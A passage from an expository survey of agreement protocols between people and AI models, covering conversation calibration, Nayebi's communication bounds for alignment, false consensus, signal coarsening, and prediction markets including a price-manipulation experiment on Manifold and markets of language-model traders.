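Both parties must satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, on the days when the person said 0.4 in round 2 and the model then said 0.7 in round 3, the event should have happened 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every other round, and the person's forecasts must meet the matching condition relative to the model's. In practice, the other party's forecasts are grouped into narrow ranges because exact values may never repeat.

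This is enough to ensure that the reply improves on the person's forecast. On those days, the person's 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.30 and the model's 0.7 has 0.21. The difference is 0.09, which equals (0.7 − 0.4)². The rest of the argument is the same as Aaronson's. A round in which many forecasts move by more than ε removes a lot of error, and a round in which few move that much ends most of the conversations.

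With perfect conversation calibration, the parties agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With a finite record, calibration is only approximate, and Collina and colleagues give a bound of 2/(δε²). The final forecasts have a lower average squared error than either party's opening forecasts, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the length of the conversation. Neither result compares the final forecasts with the pooled forecast.

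The condition doesn't assume a common prior or require anyone to reason about every possible state of the world. It is also much weaker than full Bayesian updating, because it involves only the previous message. If forecasts fall into ten ranges, there are 100 pairs of ranges to check in each round, compared with a million possible histories of six forecasts. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, so Aaronson's bound follows as a special case.

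An engineer can enforce the model's side of these conditions. Collina and colleagues show how to turn any existing model into one that exchanges forecasts in this way. The new system first gives the original model's prediction, then sets its later forecasts with an algorithm that tracks how earlier cases turned out after similar exchanges. Its forecasts stay approximately calibrated whatever the other party does.

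However, the guarantee needs a long record. The sufficient number of days grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³). Ignoring constants, that is a billion days for ε = δ = 0.1 and about 260,000 even for ε = δ = 0.25. These are worst-case figures, and a real system might do well with far fewer days, but both are far more than the number of patients any doctor will see.

### Exchanging recommendations

A doctor may find it unnatural to keep quoting probabilities, especially if there are many possible diagnoses. Collina and colleagues therefore also let the parties exchange actions. Each party names the treatment that looks best under their own forecast. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε less useful than the best available treatment, with usefulness measured from 0 to 1.

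The calibration condition changes to match. On the days when the doctor recommended a scan and the model then recommended surgery, the model's forecasts must be right on average. Its estimates of how useful a scan and surgery would be are then also right on average, so switching to surgery gains as much as the model expects. If the parties disagree by more than ε on a fraction δ of days, the average gain is at least about δε. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so agreement takes at most about

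1/(δε)

rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1. The number of possible diagnoses doesn't enter into this, although it does affect how many past cases the parties need. Exchanging full forecasts over d outcomes could take d/(δε²) rounds.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that parties who exchange their best actions may need arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that another protocol could solve with few. This is consistent with the bound above, because the bound allows approximate agreement and a fraction of days on which the parties fail to agree.

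### What the person still has to do

The person also has to be conversation-calibrated, and no algorithm can enforce that. The condition is demanding because calibration has to hold in the fourth and sixth rounds as well as the second. A doctor whose opening forecasts are well calibrated may still give the model's replies too much or too little weight.

The guarantee of agreement no longer applies if the doctor keeps repeating the same forecast regardless of the model's. Suppose the doctor forecasts 0.4, the model forecasts 0.7, and the doctor repeats 0.4. If the model is calibrated on those days, its forecast reduces the squared error by 0.09, and the doctor's repetition raises it by the same amount. The two could continue like this indefinitely, even though the model meets its own requirements.

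At the other extreme, a doctor could simply repeat whatever the model says. If the model's forecasts are calibrated, so are the doctor's, and the two agree immediately, but the doctor's own observations contribute nothing. Conversation calibration limits how misleading a person's forecasts can be, but it doesn't require those forecasts to reflect any of the person's own evidence.

The protocol also assumes that the parties act in good faith and learn the outcome of every case. Collina and colleagues therefore answer the objections about priors and computation, but not the one about honesty. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) makes the machine responsible for more of the process. The user sets rules for how the collaboration should go, and an algorithm enforces them over a series of conversations by controlling the sets of possible answers that the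 AI presents.

### Many agents and many objectives

In Collina and colleagues' version for n parties, one party acts as a hub. The hub must be calibrated with respect to each of the others, who only have to be calibrated with respect to the hub. The bound on the total number of rounds is then 2n/(δε²), which grows only linearly with n.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models aligning AI systems with people as a problem of reaching agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each assigning a value between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. With high probability, every pair of agents must end up with expected values within ε of each other for every objective. The agents need not start with a common prior.

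Nayebi proves that in some cases any protocol must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M N² log(1/ε).

Twice as many objectives require twice as many bits, and twice as many agents require four times as many. For a restricted class of protocols, in which no single bit shifts beliefs very much and the agents first establish a common prior, there is an additional term, M N² D ν. Here D is the number of possible states for each objective, and ν measures how far apart the priors were. Nayebi also gives a protocol that always succeeds, using a number of messages of order

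M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term arises because the agents have no common prior. They exchange messages until some single prior could account for all their current beliefs, then adopt it and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one depends on how much the parties know, and D is 2ⁿ when the state consists of n yes-or-no facts.

Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values in AI systems is bound to fail, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead. The lower bound supports this less than it may appear to. It grows only in proportion to M, so the communication required per objective stays the same, and the total becomes exponential only if the number of objectives does. The bound also applies to objectives and priors chosen to make agreement difficult. Human values presumably overlap a good deal, so settling one might settle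 much of another. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That is reasonable when both face the same problem, but real agents may not face the problems in the proof.

For two agents with limited computing power, one objective, a common prior and tolerances of ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi calculates an upper limit on the number of steps that has more than ten trillion digits. This limit is for one protocol, which makes the agents almost indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that agreement itself is that hard. Two agents who always answered 1/2 would meet the same tolerances without communicating. Nayebi does prove that the time can be exponential in D for protocols that rely on random sampling, because the agents may disagree about a state so rare that they almost never sample it.

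Nayebi's agents never learn the outcome, so they have to reconcile their priors by talking to each other. Collina and colleagues' parties learn the outcome after every case, so they can correct their forecasts without settling whose prior was right. Such feedback is available for tomorrow's weather or a patient's recovery, but much less so for questions about what people value, where there may never be an outcome to check forecasts against.

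## When does agreement mean that all the information has been used?

Two parties can agree on a forecast that is badly wrong. In the parity example, Alice and Bob both forecast 1/2 before communicating, although their two bits together determine the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck (2023), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a *false consensus*. It can happen because agreement only shows that neither party alone can improve on the shared forecast, and they might still improve on it by combining their evidence.

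### Signals that are independent given the outcome

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that there is no false consensus when the parties' signals are independent once we know the outcome, as with two tests whose errors are unrelated. They measure information in bits. At a probability of p, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and zero at certainty. A signal is worth the average amount by which it lowers this uncertainty. With a prior of 1/2, one test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.28 bits. Two independent tests are worth 0.46 bits together, which is less than twice 0.28.

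The proof requires only that the two signals together be worth at most the sum of their separate values. Their combined value is the value of Alice's signal plus the value Bob's adds once Alice's is known. If the signals are independent given the outcome, knowing Alice's can't make Bob's more valuable, so the bound holds. It still holds during a conversation, because each message only narrows down the speaker's own signal.

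Suppose n parties talk until no party has evidence that would give more than ε bits of information to someone who heard the whole conversation. All their unshared evidence together would then give that listener at most nε bits. For ten parties and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 bits.

This theorem is hardly needed if the parties state exact forecasts, because multiplying the odds gives the pooled forecast after one round. It is more useful when they send vaguer messages, such as "high" or "low". But the assumption is restrictive. Two analysts who have read the same credit-rating report don't satisfy it, because they share that report's mistakes.

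### Rectangle substitutes

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) allows for shared evidence. Whatever Alice and Bob say to each other, a listener can rule out some of Alice's possible signals and some of Bob's. The pairs that are left form a *rectangle*, meaning that each of Alice's remaining signals can be paired with each of Bob's. The signals are *rectangle substitutes* if, in every rectangle, learning Alice's signal reduces the squared error of someone who already knows Bob's signal by no more than it reduces the error of someone who knows only the rectangle.

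An example shows why the condition has to cover every rectangle. Alice and Bob see the same coin flip, and each also receives a private bit. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. Alice and Bob each forecast whether the bits differ, so both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, whatever their own bit. They agree from the start, but pooling their information would always give a forecast of 0 or 1, and the mean squared difference between that forecast and theirs is 0.09.

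| Reduction in error from learning Alice's signal | Without Bob's signal | With Bob's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Once the listener knows the coin flip | 0 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the signals pass the ordinary test for substitutes because most of their value comes from a coin flip that both parties saw. But once the first forecast reveals the coin flip to any listener, only the bits matter, and they are complements.

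With rectangle substitutes, near agreement does imply accuracy. If the mean squared gap between the two forecasts is g, each forecast's mean squared distance from the pooled forecast is at most 6g^(1/3). To prove this, Frongillo and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into N narrow bands:

1. If the forecasts nearly agree, Bob can usually guess which band Alice's forecast is in. Telling him the band therefore changes his forecast little, by a mean square of at most 2N√g.
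2. Once Bob knows the band, the rest of Alice's signal is worth no more to him than to a listener who knows only the band. That listener already knows her forecast to within the width of the band, so the gain is at most 4/N².
3. Choosing N = g^(−1/6) balances the two terms and gives the bound.

The cube root makes this guarantee weak. To guarantee that the forecasts are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled forecast, they would typically have to be within 0.007 points of each other. Frongillo and colleagues get a much better result from a simpler procedure, in which each party states their opening forecast to the nearest percentage point and then updates once. Both then typically end up within one point of the pooled forecast. The condition is so strong that the parties don't need a long conversation.

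This condition also makes agreement stable, since parties who nearly agree can't drift far apart later. If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the error bound rises by only δ.

Rectangle substitutes include the case where Alice and Bob read the same test, which Kong and Schoenebeck's condition excludes, but they don't include every pair of independent tests. For example, the disease discussed earlier affects 0.1% of people. If each test is positive for 90% of sick people and 9% of healthy people, a second positive result raises the probability of disease from about 1% to about 9%. The second test reduces expected squared error about eight times as much as the first, so the tests are complements by that measure, although they are substitutes when information is measured in bits.

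### Competing with a class of models

Either condition would be hard to check for a doctor and a diagnostic model. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues use a different benchmark, the best model in some class of models that use both parties' features, such as linear functions with bounded coefficients. They require the final forecasts to be about as accurate as that model, and they assume nothing about how the cases arise.

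The daily conversations work as in the earlier protocol, but Alice now has a class of models that use her features, and Bob has a class that uses his.

A forecast can be at least as accurate overall as every model in either party's class without using all the information the parties hold. In the earlier example, x₁ is independent of y and x₂ = y − x₁. If Alice has x₁ and Bob has x₂, the forecast x₂/2 is as accurate as Bob's best model and more accurate than Alice's, but x₁ + x₂ predicts y exactly.

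Collina and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, *swap regret*, which allows a different comparison model for each group of days that share a forecast. The forecasts have no swap regret if, for every v, no model in the class does better than v on the days with forecast v. The forecast x₂/2 fails this test because whenever it equals v, x₂ is 2v, so Alice's model x₁ + 2v predicts y without error.

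The protocol requires each party to have almost no swap regret against their own class, separately for each value of the other party's previous forecast. Because the classes include all constant predictions, this requirement implies conversation calibration, which leads to near agreement. Once Alice's forecasts nearly match Bob's from the previous round, one set of forecasts has almost no swap regret against either class.

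### From separate models to joint ones

The remaining step is to show that if no separate model can improve the forecasts, no joint model can either. This requires an assumption linking the two classes of models, which Collina and colleagues call the *weak learning condition*. Whenever some joint model beats the best constant prediction on a distribution of cases, at least one party must have a model that also beats it on that distribution, though possibly by much less.

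Suppose a joint model were more accurate than the forecasts. Then for some value v, the joint model would beat v on the days when v was the forecast. Because the forecasts have no swap regret, v is the average outcome on those days, so it is the best constant prediction for them. By the weak learning condition, Alice or Bob must then have a model that also beats v on those days. But that would mean the forecasts have swap regret, which contradicts the assumption. Collina and colleagues call this a boosting theorem, after the machine-learning technique of building an accurate predictor from many weak ones.

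Linear functions satisfy the condition, as does any class whose joint models are sums of one bounded function from each party. To see why, measure y from its average, and suppose f_A + f_B beats the best constant by γ. Expanding the squared error shows that the average of (f_A + f_B)y is at least γ/2. So for one party, say Alice, the average of f_A·y is at least γ/4. If |f_A| is at most C, the scaled-down model αf_A beats the constant by at least

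αγ/2 − α²C²,

which is γ²/(16C²) when α = γ/(4C²). With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees one party an improvement of only about 0.0006, but any positive amount is enough for the boosting argument.

Different cases may reach agreement in different rounds, and forecasts collected from different rounds could have swap regret. Collina and colleagues therefore run every conversation for a fixed number of rounds, even if the parties agree earlier. They show that in some round the forecasts nearly match on most days, and that later rounds can't add much error, so the final forecasts have nearly the same guarantee.

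Each party needs only a standard learning algorithm for their own features, with a separate copy for each round and each range of the other party's last forecast. Neither has to interpret the other's evidence. A human doctor would find this requirement harder to meet than conversation calibration, because it demands that no model using the doctor's own observations could improve the doctor's forecasts in any round. The guarantee also applies over the long run, and Collina and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

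### What Bayesian agreement guarantees

These results also apply to ideal Bayesians who discuss a single case. When their forecasts match exactly and are common knowledge, there is a direct argument. Let p be the shared forecast. The error y − p must be uncorrelated with every function of Alice's evidence, or she could use that function to improve her forecast. The same is true for Bob. The error is therefore uncorrelated with any sum h of a function of Alice's evidence and a function of Bob's, which gives

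mean of (y − h)² = mean of (y − p)² + mean of (p − h)².

So p is at least as accurate as any such sum, including the best linear function of all the features. This is true for every common prior, with no assumption about substitutes. For conversations that stop after K rounds, Collina and colleagues prove that the excess error over the best linear function with bounded coefficients is at most a constant times K^(−1/6). This bound shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

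The parity example doesn't contradict this, because parity isn't a sum of separate functions of the two bits. The best such sum is the constant 1/2, which is what Alice and Bob agree on. If we add the parity rule to the joint class, the weak learning condition fails, because the rule predicts perfectly but neither bit alone predicts better than a constant. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there are cases where forecasts have no swap regret against either party's class but a joint model predicts better.

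Agreement can therefore use all the information even when features are complements. For example, x₁ and x₂ are complements, but agreement uses them fully because y is their sum. Agreement can fail to use all the information when the meaning of Alice's evidence depends on what Bob saw, as it does with parity.

### Few bits and a bad agreement

In August 2026, Bedaywi, Emmons, Haghtalab and Russell examined how bad such agreements can be, in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In their model, Alice and Bob each receive a signal and send messages to Charlie, who has no signal of his own. Charlie chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. To reach agreement, Alice and Bob each repeatedly announce the action they think is best.

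In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 1,023. Charlie must name the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 1,024. A correct answer earns almost 1, or exactly 1 if the answer is 0. Whatever Alice's number is, every answer is equally likely given what she knows, so she recommends 0, which earns slightly more if correct. Bob does the same. They agree immediately, further rounds of recommendations would not change their answer, and they earn about 0.001 on average. Sending both numbers would take 20 bits and earn nearly 1.

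Bedaywi and colleagues also show that agreement may not last. They define *lasting agreement* as the point where one action looks best to each party whichever signal they might still hold, so no one learns anything from further recommendations. Suppose Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are either equal or one apart, and Charlie must say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair. Someone who holds 1 thinks "equal" is more likely, because the only alternative is that the other person holds 2, but "different" is more likely to someone who holds 500, since the other person could hold either 499 or 501.

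If both hold 500, they both recommend "different" in the first round, from which they learn only that neither holds 1 or 1,000. The range then runs from 2 to 999, and they recommend "different" again in the second round. They give the same wrong answer for 499 rounds and switch to "equal" in the 500th. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the range. Yet two bits are enough to solve the problem, because the numbers are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even.

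If rewards are never negative and some c-bit protocol earns an average reward of α, two parties in lasting agreement earn at least α/2^(c/2), which is half of α for a two-bit protocol. The guarantee gets weaker when more parties hold the evidence.

### Sending coarse descriptions

Their alternative is for the parties to describe their signals coarsely instead of exchanging recommendations. It works as follows:

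1. Before any signals arrive, an algorithm uses the joint distribution and the reward of every action to choose some groups of Alice's possible signals and some groups of Bob's. The groups may overlap.
2. Alice sends one bit for each of her groups, which tells Charlie whether her signal belongs to it. Bob does the same.
3. Charlie takes the action with the highest expected reward given those bits.

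For the game with adjacent numbers, one group per party, containing the odd numbers, would be enough. In the parity example, each party would have one group containing the bit 1.

The algorithm simplifies the problem by giving each action its average reward over all signal pairs with the same group memberships. It chooses the groups so that, for every action and every rectangle, this averaging changes the expected reward only slightly. Any protocol with few bits divides the signal pairs into a small number of rectangles, so it earns nearly the same reward in the simplified problem as in the real one. Sending the group memberships is optimal in the simplified problem, and it earns exactly the same reward in the real problem because the simplified rewards are true averages.

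If some protocol of c bits earns α, this method earns at least α − δ with a number of bits of order

2^c × min(m, 2^c) / δ²,

where m is the number of actions. The bound doesn't depend on how many signals are possible. But it is exponential in c, and this is partly unavoidable. Suppose Alice and Bob hold points in a network that are either the same or neighbors, and Charlie must say which. If we color the network so that neighbors always differ, Alice can send her color and Bob can say whether his matches. The game with adjacent numbers is a simple case with two colors, odd and even. For general networks, finding a coloring with few colors is a famously hard computational problem. Bedaywi and colleagues use this to prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), any efficient algorithm that always finds protocols for perfect decisions must sometimes use about 2^c bits.

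The bound is of limited use for problems of practical size. With c = 2, two actions and δ = 0.1, it is about 800 bits, ignoring constants, while sending two numbers up to 1,000 takes only 20 bits. The bound improves on sending everything only if each party's signal is longer than 400 bits. Each party would then have more than 2^400 possible signals, and the algorithm's running time grows with that number. The algorithm may often need far fewer groups than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

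### What each approach requires

| | Exchanging forecasts (Collina and colleagues) | Sending group memberships (Bedaywi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Outcomes of many past cases | The joint distribution and the reward of every action |
| Messages | Forecasts over several rounds | One list of bits from each party |
| Benchmark | The best model in a joint class that satisfies the weak learning condition | The reward that a short protocol could earn |
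| Main computation | Learning from each party's own features | Processing a table of all possible signal pairs |
| Result with parity | Both parties stay at 1/2 | Charlie learns the answer |

Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if a version of the weak learning condition holds for the best possible actions, then a protocol that uses a bounded number of bits can achieve close to the maximum reward. Assuming that few bits suffice is therefore weaker than assuming this condition, and it also covers parity. They acknowledge that their guarantees and those of Collina and colleagues are not directly comparable, because a limited class of models may be easy to learn even when the best possible action is unattainable.

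For the doctor and the diagnostic model, the biggest difference between the two methods is that coarsening requires a joint distribution. Nobody can list every impression a patient might make on the doctor and give its joint probability with every possible scan, so they can't use the coarsening algorithm. They can exchange forecasts without that list, but this can miss cases where the doctor's impression changes what the scan means. Coarsening is better suited to machines with a modest number of possible readings and a known model of how those readings are related. These machines could calculate the pooled forecast if they shared everything, so the only difficulty is the limit on how much they can send.

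## Do prediction markets pool private information?

Agreement protocols rely on the parties to report honestly, while a prediction market pays them for what they reveal. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Someone who believes the event has an 80% chance expects to gain on average by buying at any price below 80 cents. Each purchase pushes the price up, and other traders can learn from the change.

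In an ordinary market, every buyer needs a seller, which is a problem when only a few people know anything about the question. The economist Robin Hanson designed the *market scoring rule* to address this by having an automated operator accept every trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presented the rule as a solution for markets with too few traders, and *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) described the advantages of the logarithmic version, which is now standard.

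### Paying for improvements

In a market scoring rule, traders take turns to revise a single public forecast. Once the outcome is known, each receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. With the logarithmic score, someone who moves the forecast from p to p′ receives

b ln(p′/p) if the event happens, and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not,

where b is a constant that the operator chooses. A negative amount is a loss.

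Traders usually see this as a market in shares. Let q_Y and q_N be the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far. A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises the cost function

C = b ln(e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)),

and the current price of a Yes share is the rate at which C rises with q_Y:

p = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)).

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 0.50 and C is 69.3. Alice has a positive result from a test that is right 80% of the time, and she believes the event has a probability of 0.8. She buys 138.6 Yes shares, which raises the price to 0.80 and C to 160.9. She pays the difference in C, $91.60, or about 66 cents a share. If the event happens, she collects $138.60 and gains $47. If it doesn't, she loses the $91.60. The logarithmic formulas give the same gain and loss.

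Alice stops at 0.80 because the next share would cost slightly more than 80 cents, and she values it at exactly 80 cents. Her expected profit is $19.30 if she moves the price to 0.80, $16.70 if she stops at 0.70 and $14.80 if she goes on to 0.90. Any proper scoring rule makes her expected profit highest at her own belief, because the score she pays for the old forecast doesn't depend on her new one. A trader who looks only at the current trade, doesn't mind risk and has enough money therefore moves the price to their own belief.

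Bob then sees a positive test result. If his test is independent of Alice's, he moves the price from 0.80 to 0.94. If he read the same test as Alice, he leaves the price at 0.80. The price is right in both cases, but only because Bob knows whether his evidence overlaps with hers. An outsider with two reports of 0.8 couldn't tell the cases apart. In a market, the traders still need to know the information structure, even though the aggregator doesn't.

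The operator's loss has a fixed limit. The operator pays each trader their score minus the previous trader's score, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total payment is the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. If the opening price is 1/2, the operator loses at most b ln 2, or $69.30 here, however many people trade. For n outcomes with equal opening prices, the limit is b ln n.

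Alice's test was worth 0.28 bits, and her expected profit of $19.30 is 0.28 times b ln 2, which is $69.30 here. If the market opens at the common prior and the traders are Bayesians, the operator pays b ln 2 on average for every bit of information that enters the price. The LessWrong post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should therefore reflect how important the question is.

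### Why anyone would trade

Without a subsidy, perfectly rational traders might not trade at all. In the best-known *no-trade theorem*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that new private information gives people no reason to trade with each other if they share a prior and have already divided their risks efficiently.

Suppose Alice offers to sell Bob a contract for 60 cents. Bob should ask what she has seen that makes her want to sell. If they trade, and it is common knowledge that both expect to profit, then the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem implies that both expect to profit on average over the same set of possible states. That is impossible, because whatever one gains the other loses. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) describes an extreme case that doesn't need a common prior. If everyone knows that one participant always knows the contract's true value, no other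 participant will accept an offer from anyone.

The theorem doesn't apply to real betting markets because some people bet for fun, for insurance or because they overrate their own knowledge. Their losses finance the profits of the well informed. Under a market scoring rule, the operator funds those profits instead. The traders' total profit can then be positive, so Bob no longer has to assume that another trader's gain comes at his expense.

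### When the price ends up right

So far each trader has considered one trade at a time, but a trader with several turns might hide information now to profit from it later. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that for a broad class of contracts, called *separable*, the price still converges to the pooled forecast in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader would gain by changing only their own. For any contract that isn't separable, there is a common prior and an equilibrium for which the price doesn't converge to the pooled forecast.

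A contract is *non-separable* if there is a probability distribution over the possible states under which every trader expects the same value v, whatever their own signal, even though the pooled signals would sometimes give a different value. Otherwise it is *separable*. So when the price of a separable contract is wrong, at least one trader has evidence against it in some possible state. The proof uses this to show that if the price settled on a wrong value, someone could make an arbitrarily large expected profit by repeatedly correcting it, which can't happen in equilibrium.

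A contract that pays only if Alice's bit and Bob's bit are both 1 is separable. Suppose Alice and Bob always agree that its expected value is v. If Alice might hold a 0, v must be 0, because she would then know the contract is worthless. A contract with an expected value of 0 never pays, so 0 is the right price. The same reasoning applies if Bob might hold a 0. If neither can hold a 0, the contract always pays, and the agreed value of 1 is right. If the bits are fair coin flips, the price opens at 0.25. Alice moves it to 0.5 if she holds a 1, and Bob then moves it to 1 if he also holds a 1.

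The parity example is not separable. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012) present it as an election in *Designing Informative Securities*. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win there. An analyst in Washington knows only whether the national result will match the Iowa result. Together they know who will be president, but each alone puts the candidate's chance at one half, so a contract on the presidency stays at 50 cents.

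A second contract, on the result of the Iowa caucus, solves the problem. The caucus-goer can profit from knowing this intermediate fact by trading in that contract. The trades reveal the result, and the analyst can then correct the price of the presidential contract.

In principle, one contract can replace several. A contract that pays Alice's bit plus ten times Bob's bit is separable, and traders can read both bits from its final price of 0, 1, 10 or 11. Chen and colleagues show that a similar contract exists for any information structure in which the pooled signals identify the state. But its designer has to know that structure, and someone must eventually check the signals to settle the payout, which would be hard for something like a doctor's impression of a patient. Finding the smallest adequate set in a list of more natural contracts is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds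 it.

Separability is a demanding condition because it must hold for every prior. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) proves that only two kinds of contract are separable whatever the traders know. One pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the others. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and a middle amount in the rest. The paper also shows that if traders can buy further evidence cheaply enough, any contract that pays a different amount in every state will aggregate information. Ordinary yes-or-no contracts usually don't meet this condition, since they pay $1 in many different states.

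However, when the condition fails, the price may go wrong only for very special priors. If the two bits in the parity example are each 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the contract opens at 0.48. Alice moves it to 0.4 if she holds a 1 and to 0.6 if she holds a 0. Bob can infer her bit from the price and then move the price to the correct value, 0 or 1. The closer the probability is to 0.5, the less Alice moves the price, and the more easily a real trader would miss the change.

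The theorem also depends on traders having precise beliefs. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that a separable contract can fail to pool traders' information when some of them avoid bets because they are unsure what probabilities to assign. An experiment with human traders supported this result.

### When traders reveal what they know

Ostrovsky's result concerns the price the market eventually reaches, but a forecast is often needed sooner. How soon the price reflects the traders' information depends on whether their signals are substitutes or complements. Suppose Alice can trade, then Bob, then Alice again, with b still at 100 and the market opening at the common prior.

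| Evidence | Alice's expected profit if she reveals at once | If she waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the same 80% test | $19.30 | $0 |
| Two independent 80% tests | $19.30 | $12.60 |
| Parity, with bits that are 1 60% of the time | $1.90 | $67.30 |

With either pair of tests, Alice trades on her first turn, because Bob's trade will reduce or eliminate the value of her evidence. With parity, she waits, because her bit is nearly worthless until Bob's trade reveals his, after which she can work out the outcome.

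Chen and Waggoner prove the general result for strong versions of the two conditions, assuming that different signals always lead to different forecasts. When the signals are substitutes, traders reveal everything as early as they can in every equilibrium. When they are complements, traders withhold everything for as long as they can. They still reveal it eventually, because a trader on their last turn has no later profit to protect, but a hospital that consulted such a market halfway through would learn almost nothing from the price.

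The operator can partly control whether traders trade early or wait by choosing the scoring rule. The signals from the two rare-disease tests discussed earlier are substitutes when we measure information in bits but complements when we use squared error. The logarithmic rule therefore rewards Alice for trading first, while a market based on squared error would reward her for waiting.

### How much human markets absorb

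In laboratory markets, researchers know what information each trader has. Page and Siemroth (2021) analyzed 664 such markets from five studies. According to a summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), they found that prices absorbed almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. In an early experiment by Plott and Sunder (1988), markets pooled private information when traders had a full set of contracts, one for each possible state, but failed to do so in some other settings.

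Markets outside the laboratory have a good record of accuracy. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found that prices on Kalshi, a large American exchange, were at least as accurate as professional forecasts of inflation and GDP releases. According to sources collected in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), Manifold, which ran mainly on play money, was well calibrated and only slightly less accurate than Metaculus.

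These records don't contradict the laboratory estimate. An inflation market can match the professionals by absorbing the same published statistics, even if it misses most of what traders privately know. Nobody can calculate the pooled forecast in the field, so it is hard to tell whether a good score comes from public information alone. One study suggests that private information also matters outside the laboratory. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) used trading patterns to identify informed traders in markets that used the logarithmic rule. These traders were a small minority, but markets with them made better forecasts than markets without them.

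### Random shocks to 817 markets

Traders who learn from prices may also respond to price changes that reflect no information. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, which had about 10,000 active users, by trading at random in 817 markets between December 2023 and April 2024. In a third of the markets they bought Yes shares until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another third they bought No shares until it had fallen by 5, and they left the rest alone. Their trades reflected no information about the questions, so their effect on prices should have disappeared in an efficient market.

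It faded slowly instead. The two treated groups started 10 points apart:

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Earlier researchers had mostly expected other traders to undo such shocks quickly. When Camerer (1998) placed and then cancelled large bets at racetracks, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But racegoers have seen many similar races and may roughly agree on what the odds should be, while a Manifold trader may have little information besides the current price.

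No group of markets resisted completely, but the most resistant were those where traders had another source of information or more people were watching. Where Metaculus carried the same question, 47% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% closed, compared with 17% in smaller ones. Markets with more recent trading also resisted better. The Metaculus and trader comparisons are only suggestive, since each has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1, and busier markets may differ in other ways.

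The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 markets whose currency traders could redeem for dollars, at an average cost of about $16 a market. The gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but prices in the markets they had pushed up were still higher every day for the week they tracked.

The damage to accuracy was small. A random shift of 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected squared error, and half of the gap remaining after 60 days adds less than 0.001. Most of the markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have been expensive to move. They still think their experiment understates the danger, because a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same market. Such a person would also push in one direction, perhaps to profit outside the market.

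The persistence is hard to eliminate because it comes from the same behavior that lets markets pool information. Bob can use Alice's evidence only if he treats her trade as informative, and he can't tell an informed trade from a random one by the price alone.

### Markets of AI traders

Galanis ran the same kind of market with language models as the traders, which allows a controlled situation to be repeated hundreds of times. Three agents with £1,000 each trade in a fixed order under the logarithmic rule, with b equal to 100. There are three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a company's sales in country A will exceed a million, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The contract's value depends on all three. The agents know the rules and who can see which facts, and the software tells them how far any trade would move the price, so they don't have to calculate it.

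The four information structures differ in how much an agent must infer from other agents' trades. In each, the three facts together determine the contract's value and the contract is separable, so ideal traders would reach the right price by Ostrovsky's theorem. The fourth column shows the prices they would set on their first turns if each looked only at the current trade.

| Structure | Each agent sees | Contract pays if | Ideal prices | Median probability on the right answer |
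|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true (one is false) | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
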